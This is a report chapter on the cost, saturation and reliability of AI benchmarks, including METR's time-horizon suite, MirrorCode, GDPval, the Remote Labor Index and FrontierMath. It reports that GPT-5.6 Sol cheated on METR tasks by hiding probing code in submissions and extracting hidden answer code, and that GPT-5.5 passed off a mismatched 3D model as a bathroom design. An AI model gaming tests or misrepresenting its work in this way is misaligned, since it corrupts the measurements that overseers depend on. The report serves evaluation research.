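
METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of these with a measured human time fell from six to five (METR, 2026). The other 26 have estimated lengths. Only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer.

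GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, mainly because of the change in tasks and random variation between runs. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. This interval was narrower than before, but METR still called its intervals very wide.

The added tasks were not useful for long. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the three months to February 2026, already describes the new suite as "nearly saturated". On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it publishes the results. At the same time, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Up to that notice, the original suite had been useful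 for about 14 months, as long as FrontierMath's Tier 4, and the enlargement extended that by little more than three months.

The next measurement failed in another way. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts:

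| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which nobody knows. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most at this level.

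METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models in software and research. METR is an independent evaluator, but its own suite could not settle the question, so it relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication.

METR said in January that it was prioritising evaluations for stronger models. By March, one of its employees had written in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that colleagues might struggle to create enough new tasks of the same kind to last through the year, and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of it. In September, Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* cited METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, as saying that the organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the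 funds it had raised, which suggests that money was not the main obstacle.

The next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), came out on 20 November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Models did worse than people on one of these tasks, which involved scoring philosophical arguments.

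The lead time was therefore nearly ten months, counted from the January announcement. For the last six of those months, METR had no suite that could reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

### MirrorCode: a test that grows with the program

MirrorCode avoids much of the cost of writing long tasks by using existing programs. The model has to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. It gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run. If the documentation is unclear, the model can run the copy on an input and check the output.

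The new program passes a test only if its output matches the original's exactly. Epoch AI runs hundreds to thousands of tests for each program and counts a task as solved only if the model's version passes them all. About a third of the tests are hidden, so a model can't pass by storing a list of known inputs and outputs. The defences against cheating are also stronger than in METR's suite. Epoch AI grades each program on a separate system that doesn't contain the original, and models that it told to cheat failed to do so.

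Difficulty comes mainly from the size of the program. A builder can start with a utility of a few dozen lines and move up to a programming language of 100,000 lines, using the same instructions and grading. Nobody has to invent a harder problem or write a model solution, because the original program specifies what the new one must do and proves that the task is possible. In principle, the scale goes up to projects with tens of millions of lines, such as the Linux kernel.

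The team still has to choose each program, assemble tests from the original project, real data and AI-generated cases, and check that models can't get around the tests. On Epoch AI's podcast, Tom Adamczewski, who did most of the engineering, said that three full-time engineers would have sped up the project a lot. He guessed, with little confidence, that AI tools had doubled his speed. The finished benchmark has 25 programs, 22 of them public. Models can rebuild each program in up to six programming languages, so the public ones yield 132 tasks.

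The estimates of human time are the weak point. The best-known result is for gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI guesses that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The rebuilt program failed one of 2,001 tests, so it doesn't count as solved under the strict rule, although Epoch AI considers it nearly perfect. Adamczewski called his guess of several weeks for a similar program "extremely speculative".

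Nobody measured these times, which is understandable given the cost. At 40 hours a week and $75 an hour, one attempt at gotree would cost between $6,000 and $51,000, and three successful attempts would cost $18,000 to $153,000. The upper figure is about what METR had spent on all the baselines for its original suite, and it would pay for the human time on only one program out of 25.

MirrorCode therefore can't provide a time horizon comparable with METR's. Even with measured times, the two horizons would differ, because a MirrorCode task specifies the result far more precisely than most software work does. A model can check its output against the original at any time and determine how much is left to do. Adamczewski thought this was why models could keep making progress for so long.

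Contamination is also a problem, as it was for SWE-bench, because the programs are open source. Epoch AI screened for memorised code and found that models rebuilt some programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed to rebuild others that did. Memorisation alone therefore doesn't explain the results, but it may have helped. Three programs remain private.

The ability to raise the difficulty was needed even before release. Adamczewski had set out to make a very hard benchmark, but by the time of the podcast, models could already do many of the tasks he had created early on. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) announced preliminary results on 10 April, and its title claimed evidence of AI completing some "weeks-long coding tasks". *Links for 2026-04-12* (Axis of Ordinary, 2026) reports that models were still making progress on harder programs when they reached their token limits. Some of the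 apparent headroom therefore came from the token budget rather than the difficulty of the tasks.

The full version followed in June. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56% and that every model failed on the most complex programs. In *Import AI 466*, Clark (2026) was glad that the hardest tasks remained unsolved. Epoch AI's regular leaderboard now leaves out the smallest programs and uses 15 medium and large ones. MirrorCode could therefore still separate the leading models at release, but only because its programs varied so widely in size.

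### How long the runs take

Long tasks also delay results after the test is built. METR runs a model six times on each task, for a total of roughly 1,000 runs. It says these should in theory take about a day, since they can run in parallel and models usually work several times faster than people. In practice, an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people have to review any run that looks like cheating. METR published no time horizons for some models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in the months after their release, and it cites limited capacity as a general reason for such gaps.

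Each model on the MirrorCode leaderboard attempts each of 30 tasks three times, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt. Even if all 90 attempts run at once, the results can take a week. If each attempt cost as much as the gotree run, the total would be about $23,000. A single attempt at one of the largest tasks cost $2,600, and at that price the total would be $234,000.

That attempt lasted 19 days. Epoch AI's earlier experiments had no time limit, whereas the leaderboard would have stopped the attempt after seven days. The limit makes regular testing practical, but the leaderboard doesn't measure what a model would have finished with more time. This trade-off will get worse if models work for increasingly long periods. At a machine-learning conference in July 2026, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that evaluating a model could eventually take longer than training it,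 according to The Information.

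## GDPval and other tests graded by people

A program can check whether two command-line tools give the same output, but people have to judge whether a client would accept a floor plan. In tests of work like floor plans, the builder pays for the tasks once but pays graders again for each new model, and gets no score until they finish.

### How OpenAI built GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of professional work done on a computer. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay within the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Each occupation has 30 tasks, for a total of 1,320.

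People who work in the occupations GDPval covers wrote its tasks. They needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the expert's own finished work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote in Excel that meets World Health Organization standards. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

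Every GDPval task went through at least three human reviews, and the average was five. A generalist checked that the task met the project's rules. Someone from the same occupation then judged whether it was realistic and whether a colleague could do it with the information supplied. A third reviewer worked with the task's author until it was good enough. OpenAI's models also flagged possible faults, such as a task that seemed to need only five minutes, but the experts decided what to change.

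Experts in the occupation read the request and rank two or more pieces of work without knowing which came from a person. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work beats or ties with the human's. Claude Opus 4.1 led at launch with 47.6%. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

### An outside estimate of the cost

OpenAI's rates of pay are unknown, as Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out. An outside estimate from July 2026 puts the cost of creating the tasks at $566,296. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, calculated a cost for each occupation and added up all 44:

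30 tasks × 5 reviews × 109/60 hours × the occupation's mean hourly wage

Each occupation therefore needs 150 reviews, which would take 272.5 hours and cost $13,625 at $50 an hour. All 44 occupations need 6,600 reviews and 11,990 hours, so the total cost implies an average wage of about $47 an hour and comes to $429 per task.

The 109 minutes is the average time experts took to grade a model's work on a task they had not graded before. Wan and colleagues used it as a proxy for review time and acknowledge that the two activities differ. They left out the time spent writing and editing the tasks because OpenAI had not reported it. They have low-to-medium confidence in the result and consider it a likely lower bound.

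This total leaves out the work of doing the tasks, which could cost as much as the reviews. OpenAI values the average task at $391, based on typical wages and the time it takes to complete. If it paid experts that much to do all 1,320 tasks from scratch, the total would rise by $517,000 to about $1.1 million. The increase could be smaller because the experts based the tasks on work from their jobs, some of which they may have reused. On the other hand, typical wages are probably too low for people with 14 years' experience.

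The review time may be too high, since checking that a request is clear could take much less than 109 minutes, especially for the generalist. If reviews took half as long, they would cost $283,000. The overall estimate is still probably too low, but it isn't a firm minimum. Wan and colleagues were also comparing GDPval with their own AI-written test, which cost less than $1,000, although they concede that GDPval's tasks are better.

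### The bill for each new model

OpenAI grades models on a public subset of 220 tasks. For the launch results, each model did every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. OpenAI reports that a first grading takes 109 minutes and costs $86. At that rate, the comparisons for one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000.

Later gradings of the same task are probably quicker, and OpenAI also reports that the average comparison took "over an hour". At one hour per comparison, grading would cost $94,000 per model. The cost would be lower still if graders ranked several models' work in one sitting. Grading the seven models in the launch paper separately would have cost between $656,000 and $1.2 million, more than Wan and colleagues' estimate for reviewing the full set of tasks.

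Even with this much labour, the results are hard to repeat. Two experts grading the same work agreed 71% of the time, on a measure where picking winners at random would give 50%. When OpenAI asked other experts to look at work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, they rated the model's work better about 23% of the time. Averaging nearly 2,000 comparisons removes much of this noise, but another panel might have different standards.

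The tasks also go out of date. Over half of them depend on web research, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5% are written as if from a date that has now passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still to come. A newer model can look up what happened, so its score may improve even if it is no better at the work.

OpenAI offers an automated grader that agrees with experts 66% of the time, five percentage points below the experts' agreement with one another. The grader runs on GPT-5 and agrees less with experts about work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models favour their own responses. They don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

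Artificial Analysis uses Gemini 3 Pro to compare AI systems' work on GDPval's public tasks. This method can rank a new model without a panel of experts, but it leaves out the professionals' work, so it can't show how often a model matches them. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the best expert-graded score, 74%. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 4.6 well above the standard GPT-5.2, but Brand and Burnham could only suggest that Opus 4.6 might beat 74% if OpenAI's experts graded it.

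GDPval was by then approaching saturation. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that it has no upper limit, because OpenAI can replace the human work that models are compared against with work by increasingly strong models. The test would then still separate the leading models, but the new scores would not be comparable with the old ones. Some tasks may also leave little room to improve on the professional's work.

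### Buying finished jobs for the Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI avoided most of the writing costs by buying work that already existed. For *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), they recruited 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and bought 550 of their past projects for an average of $41 per project, or about $22,600 in total. After filtering these and adding a few dozen projects from other sources, they had 240. Each includes a brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The projects include product animations, music arrangements and interior designs.

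The 240 projects took an average of 29 hours each, according to the professionals who did them. They originally cost about $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average, though half cost $200 or less. Commissioning the same work again would therefore have cost more than six times as much as the samples did, although the samples' price excludes the staff time spent cleaning them.

The test uses real jobs, which makes it more realistic than GDPval, for which experts created the tasks. But the builders excluded work that requires talking with the client or a team, and work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leans heavily towards visual and audio work. Both tests supply all the necessary information at the start, which employers seldom do. When OpenAI cut GDPval's requests to 42% of their length in an experiment, GPT-5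 did worse.

Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects accepted. The table compares the labour needed to grade one model on this test and on GDPval, with both priced at $47 an hour, the rate implied by OpenAI's figures.

| | GDPval, public tasks | Remote Labor Index |
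|---|---|---|
| Pieces of work per model | 660 | 240 |
| Graders for each piece | 3 | 3 |
| Average time per judgement | 109 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Total time per model | 3,597 hours | 137 hours |
| Estimated cost per model | $170,000 | $6,500 |

Part of the difference is that evaluators can reject bad work quickly. At launch, 18% of the AI deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but they rejected nearly everything, and they would have agreed about as often if each had accepted 3% of the work at random. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work becomes more complex, and they suggest using more experienced evaluators and longer evaluations, both of which would raise the cost.

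The launch scores were too low to rank the systems. Manus, an AI agent, led with 2.5%, or six projects, and two others completed five each. Evaluators therefore also compared the systems with each other, and each judgement took 17.4 minutes. These comparisons can show progress on projects that no system completes, but they add another round of human work.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from mid-2026, reports much higher scores. GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3%, and Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% (38 projects). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%.

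Some of the increase since launch comes from better conditions. The first systems had an hour per project and little suitable software, according to Brand and Burnham. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised drafts. The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because of its higher prices. If every project reached that limit, a full run of Fable 5 would cost $36,000, several times the estimated cost of grading it.

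The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until earlier models received about the 3% that people had given them, then tested it on two newer models. The judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, nearly three times its human-graded score, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, more than twice its human-graded score. It mostly ranked the models correctly, but it would have shown a sixfold improvement from the earlier models to Opus 4.8, while human grading showed an improvement of about two and a half times. Any acceleration detected with this judge would therefore have been partly a grading error.

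One of GPT-5.5's projects shows why the judging is difficult. For a bathroom redesign, it delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude 3D model that didn't match the picture. A judge who doesn't open the 3D file will miss the deception.

Tests that don't depend on this kind of judgement can cover new models sooner. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 public professional tasks with verifiable outcomes, already ranks GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both released in September 2026. However, such tests include a narrower range of work, because many jobs have no outcome that a program can verify.

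### Two days of proof grading at Harvard

Mathematicians face the same problem with proofs, unless a system writes them in a form that a computer can check. The First Proof project began in February 2026 with ten problems from its organisers' own research, and gave anyone a week to attempt them. *First Proof* (2026) presented this batch as an experiment rather than a benchmark. In a more formal second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems with unpublished solutions. They finished grading the results in June.

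The systems produced 39 attempts at proofs, one fewer than planned because of a technical failure. Each needed at least two expert reports, making at least 78 in all. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, the organisers paid experts to grade the proofs over two days at Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications. Reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. Much of that time is presumably spent waiting for busy referees, so bringing them together can save months without reducing the hours they spend reading. But it gives them less opportunity to return to a doubtful step later.

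The graders accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, much as a journal accepts a paper with minor revisions. Some proofs were borderline, so the best system scored six or seven out of ten and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro scored four or five. With ten problems, one borderline decision changes the score by ten percentage points. The graders also noticed faults that checking against an answer key would not reveal, such as missing citations to other mathematicians' work. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task".

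*IMProofBench* (2025), an earlier test, depends less on such panels. It has 77 problems that each require a proof, which experts grade, along with smaller questions whose final answers a computer can check. The computer can test many models cheaply, but a correct final answer doesn't show that the model could have written the proof.

First Proof repeated its exercise with five systems and ten new problems, and published the results on 14 October 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that thirty experts reviewed the work, this time grading correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness was scored from −1 to 1, with zero for declining to answer, so a bad proof could score lower than no proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven.

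Nine is more than the previous best of six or seven, but both the problems and the grading had changed, so the increase doesn't measure progress. To extend the comparison to older systems, experts would have to read those systems' proofs of the new problems. Outside teams also need experts to read their systems' proofs. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes another system's attempt at the October problems, which a language model graded by comparing the results with the published answers. The paper notes that these grades are not reviews of the proofs.

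The referees' reports can also be used to test automated graders. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) does this with 16 of the 39 proofs from the second batch. Only three of the 16 are correct, so a grader that rejected every proof would be right 81% of the time.

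## Unsolved problems and AI-written tests as cheaper sources

Much of the cost of the tests described so far comes from experts, who write the items, check them or grade the answers. Builders have used less expert time by taking unsolved problems, which don't require anyone to invent a question or write an answer key, or by having AI models write and check the items.

### FrontierMath: Open Problems

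Epoch AI released a 14-problem pilot of this benchmark in January 2026 and the full version in July. The full set has 50 problems, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026).

A program can check the answer to an unsolved problem if the answer is an object that is hard to find but easy to test. Epoch AI's announcement of the *FrontierMath* pilot gives the example of a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetries. Mathematicians believe one exists, but no known method, including large-scale computer search, can find it. If a model proposes a candidate, a computer can quickly check whether it has the right symmetries.

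Other problems ask for a construction that works for every whole number, which no finite test can confirm. For these, the model has to submit an algorithm. The checking program, or verifier, runs it on numbers that have no known construction and are too large for a search. Success is strong evidence of a general solution but not a proof, so a mathematician confirms any solution that a verifier accepts before Epoch AI counts it.

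Working mathematicians propose the problems, mostly from their own research. They estimate how important a solution would be, how many people have seriously tried to find one, and how long the best-placed mathematician would need for an even chance of success. The time estimates ranged from a week to ten years, and the contributors warned that these might be no better than noise. An editorial board of three mathematicians then reviews the proposals. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, even a problem in the lowest of the four importance tiers must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it.

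Unsolved problems have no answer key to get wrong, but they still require expert work. Each problem needs its own verifier, and Epoch AI's main cost is paying mathematicians to formulate the problems and verifiers. Its set of unsolved problems grew by 36 in about six months, or about six a month, compared with about 40 a month for FrontierMath. Verifiers can also be wrong. Epoch AI tests them on easier variants with known solutions, but in July it still had to remove two problems because their verifiers might have missed correct answers. It sells access to the verifiers to recover some of the cost, and as of July OpenAI was the only buyer.

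Some of the problems may be impossible, and a verifier can't detect this because it only checks whether a given object works. Epoch AI roughly guesses that 10–40% of the problems have no solution it could verify. These will make up a growing share of the remaining problems as Epoch AI retires solved ones. If 10 of the 50 are impossible, then after models solve 30, half of the remaining 20 will be impossible. A long period without new solutions could mean either that progress has stalled or that few solvable problems are left. Retiring problems also leaves the benchmark without a percentage score for comparing models.

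### FrontierMath Erdős

A second benchmark of unsolved problems uses Lean, a programming language for proofs in which a computer checks every step. This lets the benchmark include problems that ask for a general proof, as most research problems do. The model has to prove either a conjecture or its negation, so false conjectures are also solvable.

The conjectures come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed many hundreds of problems before he died in 1996. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester began cataloguing them on a website in 2023. By August 2026 the site listed 1,217 problems, of which 652 were unsolved. Bloom had criticised attempts to measure AI progress by how many of them had been solved, because some are famous and others are obscure and fairly easy. For the benchmark, he chose the problems he considered most interesting and difficult. A solution had to merit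 a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

Bloom's selection yielded 68 conjectures. Contributors to Formal Conjectures, an open library that Google DeepMind maintains, had already written 50 of them in Lean. Epoch AI used AI to write the other 18 in Lean, and Bloom reviewed each one. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI describes these 18 as fairly simple, but acknowledges that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

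Such errors would matter, because a computer can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the formal statement means what Erdős intended. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI system resolved nine formal statements from seven Erdős problems. Only four of the seven problems were unambiguously solved. Whether another was solved depended on which meaning of "density" the reader chose.

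Epoch AI published the first scores on 1 September, at most about a month after Bloom's selection, compared with three to six months for FrontierMath's Tier 4. Epoch AI has not published the construction cost, but the cost was probably low because others had already done much of the work, including three years of cataloguing.

Running the test is expensive. Each model gets one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt, so a full run should cost at most $20,400. Epoch AI gives a figure of roughly $20,000 for GPT-6 Astra's run, but the actual cost was probably closer to $37,000. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom report in a footnote that attempts that reached the limit actually cost $545 to $572 each.

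GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none, so the test could not rank those four. Astra also disproved a conjecture from 1931, probably the oldest unsolved problem on the list, but the solution cost $405 and didn't count.

A lead of two problems could easily be luck. Epoch AI's additional attempts suggest that it wasn't, because Astra solved one of the two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. These extra runs had larger budgets and varied set-ups, so they don't affect the score:

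| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch AI spent over $220,000 across all attempts, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems all failed.

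The scores may also understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and fail to write it in Lean. An OpenAI model's solution to a different Erdős problem was 18 pages of ordinary prose. The later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result missing from Lean's standard library.

### What happens when someone publishes a solution

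By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. A quarter of the problems were solved within two months of the first scores.

Each published solution can contaminate the test once it is in a later model's training data. OpenAI published Lean proofs as well as papers, so a model that has memorized a Lean proof may not need to translate the paper's argument into Lean.

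The first scores are safe from contamination, because none of the models that Epoch AI had evaluated by late October had a published training cutoff later than June. For newer models, evaluators can remove every problem solved before the cutoff and compare all models on the rest, but this also removes the evidence that older models could solve any. If a new model's training data runs to November 2026, 51 problems remain. The two benchmark problems that Astra solved are removed, so its score falls to zero and it ties with the four models it had beaten. Testing older models on the remaining problems can't recover the earlier trend, because every earlier model failed them.

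The filter can also miss indirect help. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. A published solution to one could give a later model a method that works on another. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that a single insight might solve all seven, though this would surprise them.

### SPICE: an automated checker

AI can also take over work on tests that have known answers. After trying to label coding tasks by hand, Oliva and colleagues built SPICE, which checks whether existing tasks are fair but doesn't write new ones. It first prompts a model to assess whether the problem description is clear. It then gives a model the human-written fix, the tests and an outline of the project's code, and prompts it to assess whether the tests would accept other valid solutions. SPICE runs each step three times and takes the majority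 verdict.

The model usage costs $5.10 per 1,000 samples, compared with the team's estimate of $100,000 for human labelling. Elsewhere, the paper gives an upper bound of $0.51 per sample, or $510 per 1,000, which is a hundred times higher but still about half a percent of the human cost.

Accuracy is the bigger problem. SPICE identified unsolvable tasks with about 67% accuracy. On 110 samples from OpenAI's campaign, its best results matched the majority of human labels 87.3% of the time for description clarity, but only 68.5% for test quality. Members of the team also reviewed its verdicts on 48 tasks and agreed with 93.5% of the clarity verdicts and 60% of the test verdicts.

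SPICE is therefore weakest at finding the more common fault, since OpenAI's reviewers had objected to tests more often than to descriptions. If half the tasks in a collection were sound, and SPICE mislabeled a third of the sound tasks and a third of the faulty ones, a third of the tasks it kept would be faulty. The real share may be lower because the reviewers found that SPICE tended to be too strict, but it then also discards good tasks.

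It may be more useful for deciding which tasks people should check. When the reviewers disagreed with a verdict on tests, SPICE's three runs had usually given conflicting explanations. A builder could accept the verdicts with consistent explanations and send the rest to an engineer, much as Epoch AI followed its AI-assisted review of FrontierMath with a full human one.

### Questions from papers and textbooks

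Ma and colleagues designed EternalMath to turn new mathematical research into test questions. AI models look for theorems that let a reader calculate a specific number. The models then write a question with one or more values left open, and a Python script that fills in the values and computes the answer. For example, one theorem gives the "energy" of a certain network built from the permutations of n objects as 2ⁿ⁻¹ × (n − 1)! when n is prime. The script sets n = 181, and the question describes the network without mentioning the theorem.

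About 400 papers yielded 891 question templates. Ma and colleagues estimate that 95% of the suitable results they identify become usable problems, each costing less than $10 in model usage. One problem from each template would therefore cost less than $9,000 in total.

Running a script mostly shows that the code works. In the example above, the automatic checks confirm that n is on a list of primes, that the script runs without an error, and that the answer is greater than zero. A script with the wrong formula would pass all three. An audit gives better evidence. Specialists derived 100 answers themselves and agreed with 98, though with a sample of that size, the true error rate could be as high as 7%.

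Ma and colleagues discarded questions that all five of their screening models could answer. The best score on the rest was 49.4%, by GPT-5.2. On the hardest part, just over half of the test, the best score was 7.7%, by Gemini 3 Pro. That score is low partly by design, because this part contains only questions that at most one screening model had answered correctly. Gemini 3 Pro apparently helped write the questions, since the cost estimate uses its prices. If so, it helped write many questions that it couldn't answer without the source paper.

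Surprisingly, giving models the theorem and its definitions raised their scores only slightly, even though a model with the formula for the network just has to substitute 181. Ma and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in the reasoning. Faulty questions could also explain this result, but they would have to be much more common than the audit suggests.

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, from May 2026, describes a generator that works out the solution before writing the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro reads a textbook chapter and builds a graph of steps, each applying an idea from the chapter to earlier results. It then writes a multiple-choice question whose solution follows the graph. Claude Opus 4.6 checks the steps, which is easier than solving the question from scratch, and the models fix any faults they find.

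In about eight days, this produced 1,854 questions on machine learning and finance from 2,080 drafts (89%). The model usage cost $514.76, or 28 cents per question. Specialists found wrong answer keys for 3 of 100 randomly chosen questions on machine learning and none of 102 on finance. They also checked 88 questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 had failed, where wrong keys should be more common, and found only two.

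So the two models had written and checked questions that at least one of them then failed without the worked solution. The questions were also hard for other models, and the best of the twelve tested got 28% of the machine learning questions and 50% of the personal finance questions wrong. But human specialists needed only about 24 minutes per question, so the questions are far below research-level difficulty. The specialists spent 118 hours on only 290 questions. At $75 an hour, that would cost $8,850, which is 17 times the cost of generating the whole set.

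### Tasks from recorded coding sessions

*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns recordings of programmers working with AI agents into benchmark tasks. The system groups the conversations and code changes that belong to one goal, then writes a task description and hidden tests. It found 338 suitable pieces of work in 5,851 sessions and produced 242 tasks from them.

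Much of the design is for checking the tests. They must accept the programmer's finished code and reject copies that an AI agent has deliberately broken, one requirement at a time. GPT-5.6 Sol then attempts the task without seeing the tests. If the tests accept bad work or reject good work, the agent that wrote them must revise them.

To measure the effect, Lu and colleagues took 30 tasks whose tests had changed during this process. GPT-6 Astra judged whether GPT-5.6 Terra's solutions were correct, and the team compared its judgements with the test results. They did the same for two existing benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE. Engineers write DeepSWE's tasks and tests from scratch.

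| Tests | Correct solutions rejected | Incorrect solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First AI-written version | 68% | 8% |
| Revised AI-written version | 34% | 24% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33% | 40% |
| DeepSWE | 28% | 20% |

The first version of the tests made the tasks look much harder than they were. Only 22% of Terra's solutions passed, although Astra rated about 57% of them correct. With the revised tests, 48% passed. But the revised tests also accepted three times as large a share of the incorrect solutions. These 30 tasks are not a random sample, and Astra's judgements may themselves be wrong, but the comparison shows how easily faults in an AI-written test can make a task look harder than it is.

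Kimi K3 had the best result on the full set of 242 tasks, solving 39.3% in its strongest set-up. Lu and colleagues did not report scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, which built the tasks, or for GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear whether the strongest models would fail them. They may not, because each task comes from work that a programmer had already completed with an AI agent's help.

### Cheap questions and hard questions

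These results indicate that a model can write a question it couldn't solve unaided, provided it has information the question leaves out, such as a theorem, a worked solution or finished code. That advantage shrinks as models get better at working out the missing information. None of the three AI-written tests had a published score for GPT-6 Astra, so no one has yet shown that such a pipeline can produce sound questions that the strongest models fail.

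A builder could keep generating cheap questions and save only those that the strongest model gets wrong, but every question with a wrong key would also survive, as with the filter for Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows the cost per sound question if each draft costs 28 cents and 2% of drafts have wrong keys, which is close to the rates found in the two audits above. The costs include paying a specialist $75 an hour to check every surviving question and discard the faulty ones.

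| Sound drafts the strongest model solves | Wrong keys among surviving questions | Cost of writing | Cost of checking, 24 minutes each | Cost of checking, 40 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6% | $1 | $32 | $3,200 |
| 95% | 29% | $6 | $42 | $4,200 |
| 99% | 67% | $29 | $91 | $9,100 |

Writing stays cheap even when the model can solve 99% of the sound drafts. Checking is the main expense, and its cost depends on how long a specialist takes. The 24-minute figure comes from the textbook questions, and 40 hours is roughly what physicists spent on each CritPt challenge. At 40 hours, checking in the last row costs more than the $7,500 that authors reportedly earned for each Tier 4 problem. The assumed error rate is probably too low for questions that hard, and the calculation also assumes that specialists can still check them.

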